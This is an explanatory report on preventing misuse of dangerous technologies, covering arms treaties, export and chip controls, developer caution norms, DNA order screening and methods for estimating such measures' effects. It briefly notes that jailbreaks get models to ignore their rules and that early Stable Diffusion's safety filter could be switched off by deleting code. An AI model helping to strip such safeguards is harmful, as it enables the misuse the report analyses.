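# Preventing the use of dangerous technologies: norms, access restrictions and political change

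## What this kind of prevention is and what it acts on

Implementation-related prevention covers measures to stop people from acquiring, building or using a dangerous technology, rather than from inventing it. Examples include a treaty under which states give up chemical weapons and a law that requires companies to get a licence before selling centrifuges abroad. The term is not established. People who work on such measures mostly speak of arms control, non-proliferation, export controls or, in AI, preventing misuse.

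Development-related prevention, by contrast, slows, redirects or stops the research that would make a dangerous technology possible. Its best-known version is differential technological development, which *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The strategy is to hold back harmful technologies, especially those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and to speed up technologies that protect against such an outcome. Refusing to fund a project to make a virus more contagious is development-related prevention, whereas checking who orders synthetic DNA acts on implementation.

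If people sooner or later invent most of what can be invented, much depends on what happens after a technology is invented. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but only nine states have them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). It is harder to tell how much treaties and export laws have contributed to this restraint, since many governments may never have wanted the bomb.

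Inventing and building are hard to separate in AI. Training a new frontier model is partly research, because its developers learn what the model can do only once they have it. A country that cannot buy advanced chips loses some of its ability to do that research as well as to run the resulting models. Chip controls still count as implementation-related, because they work by restricting who has the means to build and run these models.

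### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens, response lowers the chance that it becomes global, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to recover. In the paper's example of terrorists who release an engineered virus, keeping the group from getting the virus is prevention, containing the outbreak is response, and shelters or isolated communities that the disease never reaches are resilience. A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the paper argues for splitting a large enough budget between them. Most uses of the weapons that treaties and export controls cover would fall far short of extinction, but smaller disasters can also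 be prevented, contained and recovered from, in that order.

The prevention layer described by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is much wider than implementation-related prevention, as it also includes asteroid deflection, laboratory safety and limits on research. Their classification of man-made risks helps show which part of the layer depends on who acquires and uses a technology. It sorts risks by how many people it takes to trigger them and by whether those people foresee or intend the harm. A malicious risk comes from a small group that means to do widespread damage, and a conflict risk comes from large numbers of people setting out to harm one another, as in war. Implementation-related prevention mainly addresses these two kinds of risk. It applies only partly to accidents. A faulty early-warning system could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted, so softening hostile intentions helps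 only indirectly, whereas having fewer weapons in fewer hands removes some of the places where the fault could occur.

In most wars, they write, the parties intend the harm only as a means to something else, and fail to reach outcomes that all of them would prefer. Prevention between states can therefore work by changing the bargain, even if the parties remain just as ruthless.

### Intention and capability

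Deliberate harm requires an actor who wants to cause it and is able to. Defence analysts express this as "threat = capability x intent", an adage that Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer's more careful version combined *estimated* capability and *estimated* intent to give the *perception* of a threat, since a government has imperfect knowledge of its rival's weapons and knows very little about its intentions. Because the two factors are multiplied, reducing either to zero removes the threat. For example, the United States does not treat France as a threat, even though French nuclear weapons could destroy American cities.

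When intentions improve but capabilities remain, the danger can return as quickly as relations worsen. Greenhough oversimplifies in presenting the end of the Cold War as the prime example of intent falling to zero while the weapons remained. According to figures that Geo News reproduces, the nine nuclear states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, and the New START treaty limiting those two countries' arsenals expired in February 2026.

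Intention includes both wanting to do something and being willing to accept the consequences. Many people hold violent opinions and never act on them, and a state may want a weapon but judge that sanctions or a rival's reaction would outweigh the benefits. Prevention can therefore try to change what people and states want, or make the consequences of acting worse for them. This also explains how punishment after one event can prevent the next. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) counts sanctions on perpetrators as a response to harm, and adds that they discourage others.

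Capability consists of equipment, materials, knowledge, skill and money. An actor usually needs all of these, so removing one may be enough, even if it isn't the novel one. For example, a new toxin designed by an AI system harms nobody until someone produces and distributes it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that much of the export control tied to the Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way, limiting access to the chemicals and their precursors more than to information about how poisonous they are.

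Measures that limit what actors can obtain are supply-side measures, and those that reduce what actors want are demand-side measures.

### The levers

Militarisation interest is how much armed forces and governments want to turn a technology into weapons or military systems. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, treats it as a balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, with military value mattering most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can do what they do. Chemical weapons have military uses too, but for most states the suffering they cause and the fear of retaliation in kind outweigh those uses. People can therefore try to lower militarisation interest by stigmatising a weapon, showing that it offers little military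 advantage, or assuring each side that the other will abstain. States also give up a weapon more easily when they have a good substitute. They gave up lasers that blind permanently but kept "dazzlers" that blind temporarily, so they lost very little military capability.

A second approach is to restrict the technology itself. For weapons, this means that those who have them do not share the weapons or their designs. For AI models, Anderljung and Hazell list milder options: developers can check customers against lists of known scammers or sanctioned parties, filter users' requests and the model's outputs, and cut off people who break the rules. Most of these options depend on users reaching the model through the developer's own interface rather than having a copy. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. In early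 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Governments can also restrict prerequisite equipment, meaning the machines, materials or components needed to build the technology, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium, DNA synthesisers and AI chips. Inspectors can count physical goods and customs officers can stop them, which is much harder to do with digital files. The approach works best at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling them controls the whole chain. But nearly all such equipment is dual-use, meaning usable for peaceful as well as harmful purposes, so any refusal may deprive a hospital, power station or university of equipment it needs. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they would accept restrictions on capabilities only where the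 potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted restriction is available.

Caution norms, which are newer, are expectations among AI developers that they test, limit, delay or withhold systems that could do grave harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early statement of the idea, urged researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, to look into assessing risks before publication, and to build a "culture of responsibility". Two of its authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, one of the firms the norm applies to. A caution norm acts on the developer's intentions, or at least on how much risk the firm will run, and it also restricts access for everyone who would have used a withheld system.

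The last lever is political change, which alters who governs, what governments fear, or what grievances drive a movement. Examples include the end of a rivalry, an alliance that makes a state feel safe without its own deterrent, the fall of a regime, and efforts against extremism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend international institutions and cooperation to reduce conflict risks, and work against extremism to reduce malicious ones. They also note that a regional war that never becomes a global catastrophe can still wreck the cooperation on which other defences depend. Political change can't be ordered like an export ban, but it may be the only lever that can influence an actor who already has everything it needs.

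### Which levers reach which actors

Rickli and Vllasi (2025) observe that analysts who judged threats by capability and intention very often had states in mind and tended to overlook the complications other actors bring. This matters for prevention because a measure that influences a government may have no effect on a terrorist cell.

Great powers are the hardest to deny a technology, because they make much of what they need and write a large share of the export rules. Advanced chips are a partial exception, because their supply chain depends on a handful of firms in a few countries. The measures that do influence great powers are mostly on the demand side, and even there shame has less effect than one might hope. CNAS argues that in the heat of war, armed forces are restrained by fear of enemy reprisal rather than by international disapproval. On the other hand, there are few great powers,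 and an agreement is easier to reach when few have to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful arms control treaties despite their hostility.

Outsiders have more ways to influence smaller states. These states import more of their equipment and depend more on trade, and some rely on a stronger ally for protection, so suppliers can refuse to sell to them, other governments can sanction them, and allies can reassure them.

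Groups and individuals cannot sign treaties, and a norm among states binds them only if some state enforces it. Police and intelligence services can sometimes discover a group's intentions, because groups recruit, communicate and quarrel, but a lone individual may give no sign at all. Preventing attacks by these actors therefore depends almost entirely on limiting their capabilities, which new technology spreads. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to lower the cost of attacks and so allow more people to carry them out. The European Leadership Network's *Existential threats beyond the bomb* also identifies accessibility as one way new biotechnologies differ from nuclear weapons.

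Firms seldom wish to do harm. Governments have traditionally dealt with them as suppliers, through licences and penalties, but an AI company both builds and supplies its product, and may know more about what that product can do than the officials who regulate it. Laws, customers and norms of caution can all influence the company. Blame can too, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that people who expect to be held culpable avoid causing risks but also hide those they have caused.

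### The main instruments

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 states parties. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and commits the nuclear-weapon states to pursuing disarmament. Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review ended without agreement for the third time in a row, though the treaty remains in force.

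The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no body to carry out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids the same activities for chemical weapons and also bans their use, and an organisation in The Hague carries out inspections under it. *The Limits of Dual Use*, an article about neuroscience in Issues in Science and Technology, finds that oversight under both treaties is too weak to keep up with new capabilities.

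The supplier groups are informal clubs of exporting states that agree on lists of goods to control, which each member enforces through its own export law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. A third group covers missiles, and a fourth covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Export control now extends well beyond hardware, and Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) discuss its application to cryptography, intrusion software and AI.

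The current US controls on chip exports began in October 2022, when the US restricted sales of AI-relevant chips to China. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the aim was to thwart what the US government considered Chinese misuses of AI, such as domestic surveillance. The US has revised the rules several times since.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons cover systems that *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) defines as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks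 on AI killer robots* (2026).

Developers' safety frameworks put the caution norm in writing. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use these frameworks to name the capabilities they would regard as dangerous, explain how they test for them, and describe the safeguards they intend to have in place when a model has those capabilities. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

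## How the effect of such measures is estimated

The effect of a measure is the difference between the harm that happens with it and the harm that would have happened without it, but researchers can observe only one of the two. If a government screens chemical exports for twenty years and sees no chemical attack, the screening may have worked, or nobody may have wanted to attack. Estimates therefore rest on models and judgement at least as much as on records.

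### A simple model

The simplest model multiplies the number of actors by three shares:

expected misuses per year = actors × share who want to × share of those who can × share of those who succeed

In an invented case with 200 actors, 2 per cent want to misuse a technology in a given year, 5 per cent of those are able to try, and 10 per cent of the attempts succeed. This gives 200 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.02 events a year, or one every fifty years on average. If a restriction halved the share able to try and nothing else changed, the rate would fall to 0.01 events a year, or one every hundred years on average.

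| Case | Want to | Can | Succeed | Events a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.020 | – |
| Access halved | 2% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.010 | −50% |
| Access halved, more actors want the technology | 3% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.015 | −25% |
| Access halved, some actors lose interest | 1.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.0075 | −62.5% |

The third row complicates the estimate because a refusal may increase demand. A buyer who is refused may decide that the supplier is hostile, or that anything so closely guarded must be worth having. If this raises the share who want the technology from 2 to 3 per cent, half the benefit disappears, and at 4 per cent all of it does.

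Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them has the same effect on the product. The model alone is therefore no basis for choosing between export controls and diplomacy. That choice depends on which factor is easier to reduce and on whether reducing it changes the others.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a model of this kind to estimate the yearly chance that a "lone wolf", meaning an individual or a very small group, causes an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with a given education and enough money by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would also get past obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try. He then multiplies the resulting number of attacks by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does, to estimate the harm. His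 baseline estimate is a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a seventyfold range.

The quality of the evidence varies widely between the factors. Righetti rates it high for the number of people, which education statistics help to estimate, and for the severity of an epidemic, which data from natural pandemics help to estimate. He rates it low for laboratory success and for the share of people who would try, though he adds that security services may hold private data on that share. Demand-side measures act on this share, which is one of the factors outside researchers know least about.

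### When the willing are also the able

The table is based on the assumption that wanting to misuse a technology and being able to are unrelated. Of the 200 actors, four want to and ten, or 5 per cent, are able to, so an average of 0.2 actors would fall into both groups. If the four had spent years acquiring the skill, however, two of them might be among the ten. With a success rate of 10 per cent, the average number of events would then be 0.2 a year instead of 0.02, a tenfold increase, even though 2 per cent of actors still want to misuse the technology and 5 per cent still can.

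The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it stops. Suppose ten actors are able to cause harm with a technology and two of them would do so. Restrictions tend to stop the least skilled and worst funded first, so one that stops five of the ten may miss both dangerous actors and leave the risk unchanged. An estimate based only on the number of actors stopped would put the reduction at 50 per cent. A customer check that stopped just one of the two dangerous actors would halve the risk.

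Righetti's model includes this kind of link. He assumes that each year 0.3 in a million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training would try to make a virus for an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 in a million others. Multiplying his figures together shows that these biologists make up about 7 per cent of the people who could make a virus in a laboratory, but roughly half of those who could and would try.

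In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI systems coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, which raises the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to try. It would have risen even less if Righetti had not also doubled those groups' inclination, on the grounds that more people will attempt something they expect to succeed at.

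The reverse of that assumption supports the last row of the table, where a restriction both obstructs and discourages people. The third row assumes that a restriction makes people try harder. Both effects are plausible, probably for different actors. A lone attacker who learns that suppliers screen orders may give up, while a government whose rival has cut off its supply of chips may spend more on making its own.

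States cause a further difficulty because the model treats each actor's decision as independent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a linear risk, in which a malicious actor moves directly from a capable model to harm. Multiplication suits such risks but suits arms races poorly, because one state's bomb changes how much its neighbours want one. Chin's own method uses a flowchart of the steps from hazard to harm, without numbers, to find points where a measure could interrupt them. This avoids false precision, but a government cannot determine from a flowchart which interruption is worth paying for.

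### Measures that only delay

The calculation is different for a restriction that fails after some years. Suppose that the one in the example halves access for five years, after which smugglers or domestic producers make up the shortfall. The expected number of events over twenty years falls from 0.40 to 0.35, a reduction of 12.5 per cent, which is a quarter of the 50 per cent reduction in the first year. If domestic producers end up supplying more than foreigners would have, so that from the sixth year 6 per cent of willing actors can get the technology instead of 5, the expected number rises to 0.41 and the measure has done slight harm.

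Delay is more valuable if another protective measure is coming. If a new detector will halve attackers' success from the sixth year regardless of what anyone does, the five-year restriction cuts the twenty-year total from 0.25 to 0.20, a reduction of one fifth. This is because the restriction covers the years when nothing else protects people.

Measures that only delay attackers can still prevent attacks if the attackers give up before finishing. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32 per cent would still be working after three months, 8 per cent after a year and 4 per cent after two years. On those figures, a measure that stretched a three-month task to a year would stop three quarters of the people who would otherwise have finished it. The estimate is uncertain, and his range for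 the one-year figure runs from 2 to 30 per cent. He based it on terrorist case studies and a survey of experts, and used data on diets, gym membership and New Year's resolutions as a sanity check.

Governments are more patient, so a measure may only delay one that has decided to build a weapon. The benefit is then the years without the weapon, plus the chance that the government falls or changes its mind during them. Studies of nuclear assistance try to measure such delays.

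### The misuse chain and the cost to legitimate users

The discussion so far has left out the drawbacks of restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell include them, and start by asking at which stage of a misuse a measure acts. Their "misuse chain" has three stages: an actor acquires the capabilities, the misuse does harm, and other people respond. With faked pornographic images, for example, a developer can stop its model from producing them, a social media platform can find them and stop them spreading, and a court can punish whoever made them. In the simple model, the first measure lowers the share of people who can misuse the technology, the second lowers the harm of each successful misuse, and the third lowers the share who want to misuse it, provided that people expect to get caught.

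Measures at the first stage are usually the least targeted, because the people applying them know least about the user's intentions. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from an engineer who defends it, but the difference is clear by the time someone has broken in. Anderljung and Hazell think this is partly why societies mostly deal with crime by punishing it afterwards.

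They express the trade-off between stopping misuse and losing beneficial use as a product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Multiplied out, the top of the fraction is the harm that the measure prevents and the bottom is the benefit that it destroys, so a result above 1 speaks for the measure, leaving aside what it costs to run. (In its prose the paper defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but the equation only makes sense in this direction.)

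If a model has one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 2 per cent of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 45, and the product is 4.5. If the filter instead blocks 20 per cent of legitimate uses, the product drops to 0.45, and the filter does more harm than it prevents. Real detectors can be closer to the second case. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. Blocking the text it flagged would do more good than harm only if the misuses did, in total, more than about a third as much harm as the legitimate uses did good.

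In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter statement of the argument, Anderljung and Hazell treat their three conditions for a restriction (grave harm, weak alternatives and good targeting) as considerations that add up, and say restrictions are most warranted when some or all of them hold. Nuclear weapons easily meet the first two, since they are enormously destructive and defence against them is poor. Anderljung and Hazell also favour restricting drug-discovery models, which two researchers showed in 2021 could also propose thousands of toxic molecules. They would put these models behind a controlled interface, though they expect checks by chemical suppliers to matter more. For phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, they prefer other measures because a filter can hardly tell such emails from marketing. They would have developers log suspicious requests and make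 AI-written text traceable, which burdens honest users very little.

Effects on third parties can count for or against a restriction. Shutting academics out of frontier models weakens outside scrutiny of those models. Spam filters, however, made email worth using, and the paper cites an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam without them. The formula counts a blocked attacker as harm prevented, even if he soon gets the same thing from another supplier.

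### Rating technologies by judgement

Few of these quantities are available for weapons that do not exist yet, so some researchers rate the technologies instead. Aird and Aldred's *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* (2023) grades 17 developments on importance, likelihood and "steerability", which is how far well-meaning people could influence whether and how a technology is developed and used. Advances in AI score medium to high on importance and likelihood, and medium on steerability. Atomically precise manufacturing, the hypothetical assembly of products atom by atom, scores high on importance and low on likelihood. None of the 17 scores above medium on steerability, and nine score below medium.

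Aird and Aldred call the grades very quick, rough guesses. The importance grade assumes that the development happens, so a reader who looks only at that column will worry too much about unlikely developments. The likelihood grade combines whether a development will happen with how soon. The steerability grade mainly reflects what people associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, could achieve, usually by influencing the American government. A "medium/low" grade therefore doesn't measure what that government could achieve itself.

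The grades also don't measure what any particular measure would accomplish. A companion post from Rethink Priorities, a think tank, comes closer by rating goals. It predicts that progress on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons would reduce risk moderately and be hard to achieve. It also warns that reasonable-sounding goals can backfire in this field because so much depends on deterrence. For example, a measure that made nuclear war less destructive might also make it more likely.

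Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers catastrophes that people might cause with very advanced AI. He sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might enhance them. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, followed by autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons come last. He also scores disaster scenarios from 1 to 10 on how likely they are and on how likely they would be to ruin humanity's prospects permanently. He writes that these scores reflect "initial intuition and judgement", not rigorous analysis. He builds on an earlier survey of AI researchers, who were also unsure of their estimates and rated their confidence in them at a median of 2 out of 7.

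Ratings like these can help someone decide what to study next. They can't serve as inputs to the simple model, because a grade of "medium" doesn't specify an amount, and a score of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice the risk of a score of 4.

### Asking experts for probabilities

In forecasting studies, researchers ask people directly for probabilities. The largest such study on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions.

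The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25 per cent. With two safeguards also in place, it fell to 0.4 per cent. The first was that AI companies would keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The second was a legal requirement for firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore judged that the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points added by AI.

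This is about as direct an estimate of an access restriction's effect as anyone has produced. But the experts were told to assume that the safeguards were in place, so the 0.4 per cent figure doesn't account for the possibility that governments never pass the law. The sample may also over-represent worried experts, since the institute recruited partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity.

A median also doesn't show how much a panel disagrees. The confidence interval on the institute's chart shows how precisely the study estimates the panel's median, not how far apart its members are. Righetti, who used the same survey, found that the answers to one question split into two clusters, and gave them little weight for that reason. In a follow-up with a different panel of 77, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median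 of 0.3 per cent for a similar question that counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks. A quarter of the panel answered 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 1 per cent or more. These two groups' estimates differ by at least a factor of 200, so they may disagree sharply about whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than specialists did. In the 2025 study, the two groups roughly agreed.

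Forecasts of this kind are hard to check, since one year without the forecast event proves nothing, but parts of them can be checked. Most experts expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had also said that this result would raise the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent, yet the panel of 77, questioned after it had happened, still gave a median of 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the panels differed, but it suggests that people find it hard to predict how much a piece of news will change their estimates.

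The second check was an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster on Parry and colleagues' panel expected 12 per cent to succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. In fact, 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI and 5.2 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and virologists' the least. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

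That trial measured one factor of the model, the share of people with the ability, for one generation of AI systems, and could not measure the share who would want to. It still improved on most earlier work, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes as nascent, and often speculative or limited in the maturity and openness of its methods.

### Why the historical record misleads

Counting past events cannot replace this guesswork, because the events are too rare. In the first example, a restriction cuts the rate from 0.02 to 0.01 events a year. The chance of seeing no event in 25 years is 61 per cent without the restriction and 78 per cent with it, so 25 years without an event is only weak evidence that the restriction worked. Researchers would need about 150 years without an event to rule out the higher rate by the usual statistical standard. By the same standard, the actual record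 of 81 years without a nuclear attack is compatible with a yearly chance of attack as high as 3.6 per cent.

Researchers can estimate a measure's effect by studying events more common than the catastrophe itself, such as attempts, purchases or the start of weapons programmes. This gives them more cases, but selection effects can bias the estimate. Participants might have shown restraint even without the measure, so crediting it with their restraint can overstate its effect.

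Suppose that 20 of 100 states have some interest in a weapon, and that 40 per cent of those 20 will pursue it whether or not they sign a treaty. The other 80 never will. When a treaty opens for signature, 75 of the uninterested states and five of the interested ones join. Two of the 80 members (2.5 per cent) pursue the weapon, compared with six of the 20 states outside (30 per cent). The treaty appears to cut the rate of pursuit by more than nine tenths, even though the example assumes that it has no effect.

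The solution in this example is to compare members and outsiders with the same level of interest. Among interested states, two of the five members and six of the 15 outsiders pursue the weapon, 40 per cent in both groups. Researchers cannot observe interest directly, so they use indicators such as a hostile neighbour, a protecting ally or the size of a country's industry, and compare members with non-members that resemble them. Any differences in interest that the indicators miss still distort the estimate. Researchers have had to deal with this problem in statistical work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

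With export controls, the bias is in the opposite direction. Suppliers refuse the buyers they suspect, so the states that face the strictest controls are also the ones trying hardest to get the weapon. Simply comparing these states with others would make the controls look useless, or even like a cause of proliferation. Researchers therefore look for changes in controls that had nothing to do with the buyer, such as a supplier tightening its law because of a domestic scandal. They can compare the buyers who depended on that supplier with those who did not, before and after the change. Such cases are scarce, and the results for one supplier may not apply to others.

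Secret programmes introduce errors into the data. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge biological weapons programme in breach of it. South Africa disclosed only in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. A researcher who relied on official declarations in 1985 would have wrongly recorded the Soviet Union as a success for the treaty and South Africa as a state without the bomb. Later researchers can use archives and confessions to correct such errors, but not for programmes that are still hidden. Careful researchers also repeat their analysis with several plausible start and end dates for each programme.

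Historians can also use archives to study more directly what would have happened without a measure. They can examine what officials were considering when they gave up a programme, and whether a refused shipment, a treaty, an ally's promise or the programme's cost influenced them most. The weakness of this approach is that governments often claim they acted on principle when they lacked the money to continue.

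Finally, an actor who cannot get one weapon may choose another. Righetti notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, turned to the nerve agent sarin after failing several times to make biological weapons. A study that counted only biological attacks would treat this as a complete success. Measuring harm from all the weapons the actor might have chosen avoids this error. If half of the blocked attackers switch to a weapon a fifth as deadly, the restriction keeps 90 per cent of its benefit, but it keeps only half if the substitute is just as deadly. States also switch weapons, and Rethink Priorities suggests that complete nuclear disarmament might lead some to develop other dangerous technologies to fill the same role.

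## The case for restricting access to technology and equipment

People who want to restrict access to dangerous technology usually start by arguing that equipment is easier to control than intentions. An attacker's plans are hidden and can change quickly, but a supplier can refuse to sell equipment without knowing what the buyer plans to do with it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for restricting access to AI technology and equipment. It treats great powers differently from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Great powers have a lot to lose, so threats can restrain them. The paper describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project, for instance by hacking its data centres. Rogue actors are less predictable, so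 the paper proposes limiting what they are able to do, partly to protect the standoff, since threats lose their force if an extremist faction obtains a large stock of AI chips.

The paper proposes three kinds of security. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. Information security protects research ideas and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. AI security uses safeguards to stop terrorists from exploiting the systems companies offer to the public. The paper bases these on the tracking of enriched uranium, the secrecy around weapon designs and the screening of DNA orders.

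Hendrycks and colleagues write that export controls "have helped make WMD catastrophes rare in history". They don't try to separate the effect of the controls from a lack of interest in the weapons, so this claim needs testing against the record of weapons programmes.

Another argument for restrictions is that defences may not keep up with the threats. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about investing heavily in defensive technologies while leaving AI lightly regulated, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI everywhere. A halt would be development-related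 prevention, but it would depend largely on the same control of chips.

### Nuclear supplier lists and licences

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in 1975, after India exploded a nuclear device using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 member governments. The group says it never decides collectively on a sale (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

A firm that wants to export nuclear equipment applies to its own government, whose officials consult two lists. The first, the Trigger List, covers nuclear material and equipment made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and exporting anything on it triggers a demand for inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have required any buyer state without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its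 nuclear activities, including those that use nothing imported. The buyer's government must also give formal assurances, including that it will not pass on the most sensitive items without the supplier's consent. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, lists further conditions for enrichment and reprocessing equipment, such as an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Even if the buyer meets every condition, the exporting government is supposed to refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

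The second list covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools and lasers. The members added it in 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make equipment on the Trigger List. They include only items they consider both "significant" and "controllable". Officials assess the risk that the buyer will misuse the item, rather than applying fixed conditions of supply. A government that refuses a sale notifies the other members, who must consult it before approving the same sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy, and it stops a buyer from simply going to the next supplier. Since 2004, a "catch-all" rule has also let governments stop exports of unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

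In Britain, exporting controlled goods without the right licence is a crime, according to the official guidance *Export of nuclear equipment material and technology trigger list requirements*. The guidance also shows that an item's intended use can determine whether it is on the Trigger List, since nuclear-grade graphite is included only if it is for a reactor.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. This suggests that the controls do little to hinder peaceful users, though the record of refusals excludes buyers who never applied because they expected to be turned down. The members can also make exceptions to their rules for political reasons. In 2008 they agreed to allow exports to India's inspected civilian facilities,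 although India had never joined the treaty and kept its weapons.

When officials let some buyers have an item on the dual-use list and refuse it to others, they have to judge what each buyer intends. The claim by supporters of restrictions that controlling equipment avoids having to guess at intentions is therefore true only of controls that apply to everyone.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA by sending a company the genetic sequence they want. A company that screens its orders uses software to compare the sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match may be innocent, and a specialist reviews the flagged orders. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a legitimate need for the material. It then fills the order, asks for more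 information or refuses.

Each check can catch threats the other misses. The sequence check can work even if the customer lies convincingly, but it depends on a list of known threats and may miss a newly designed one. The company then has only the customer check.

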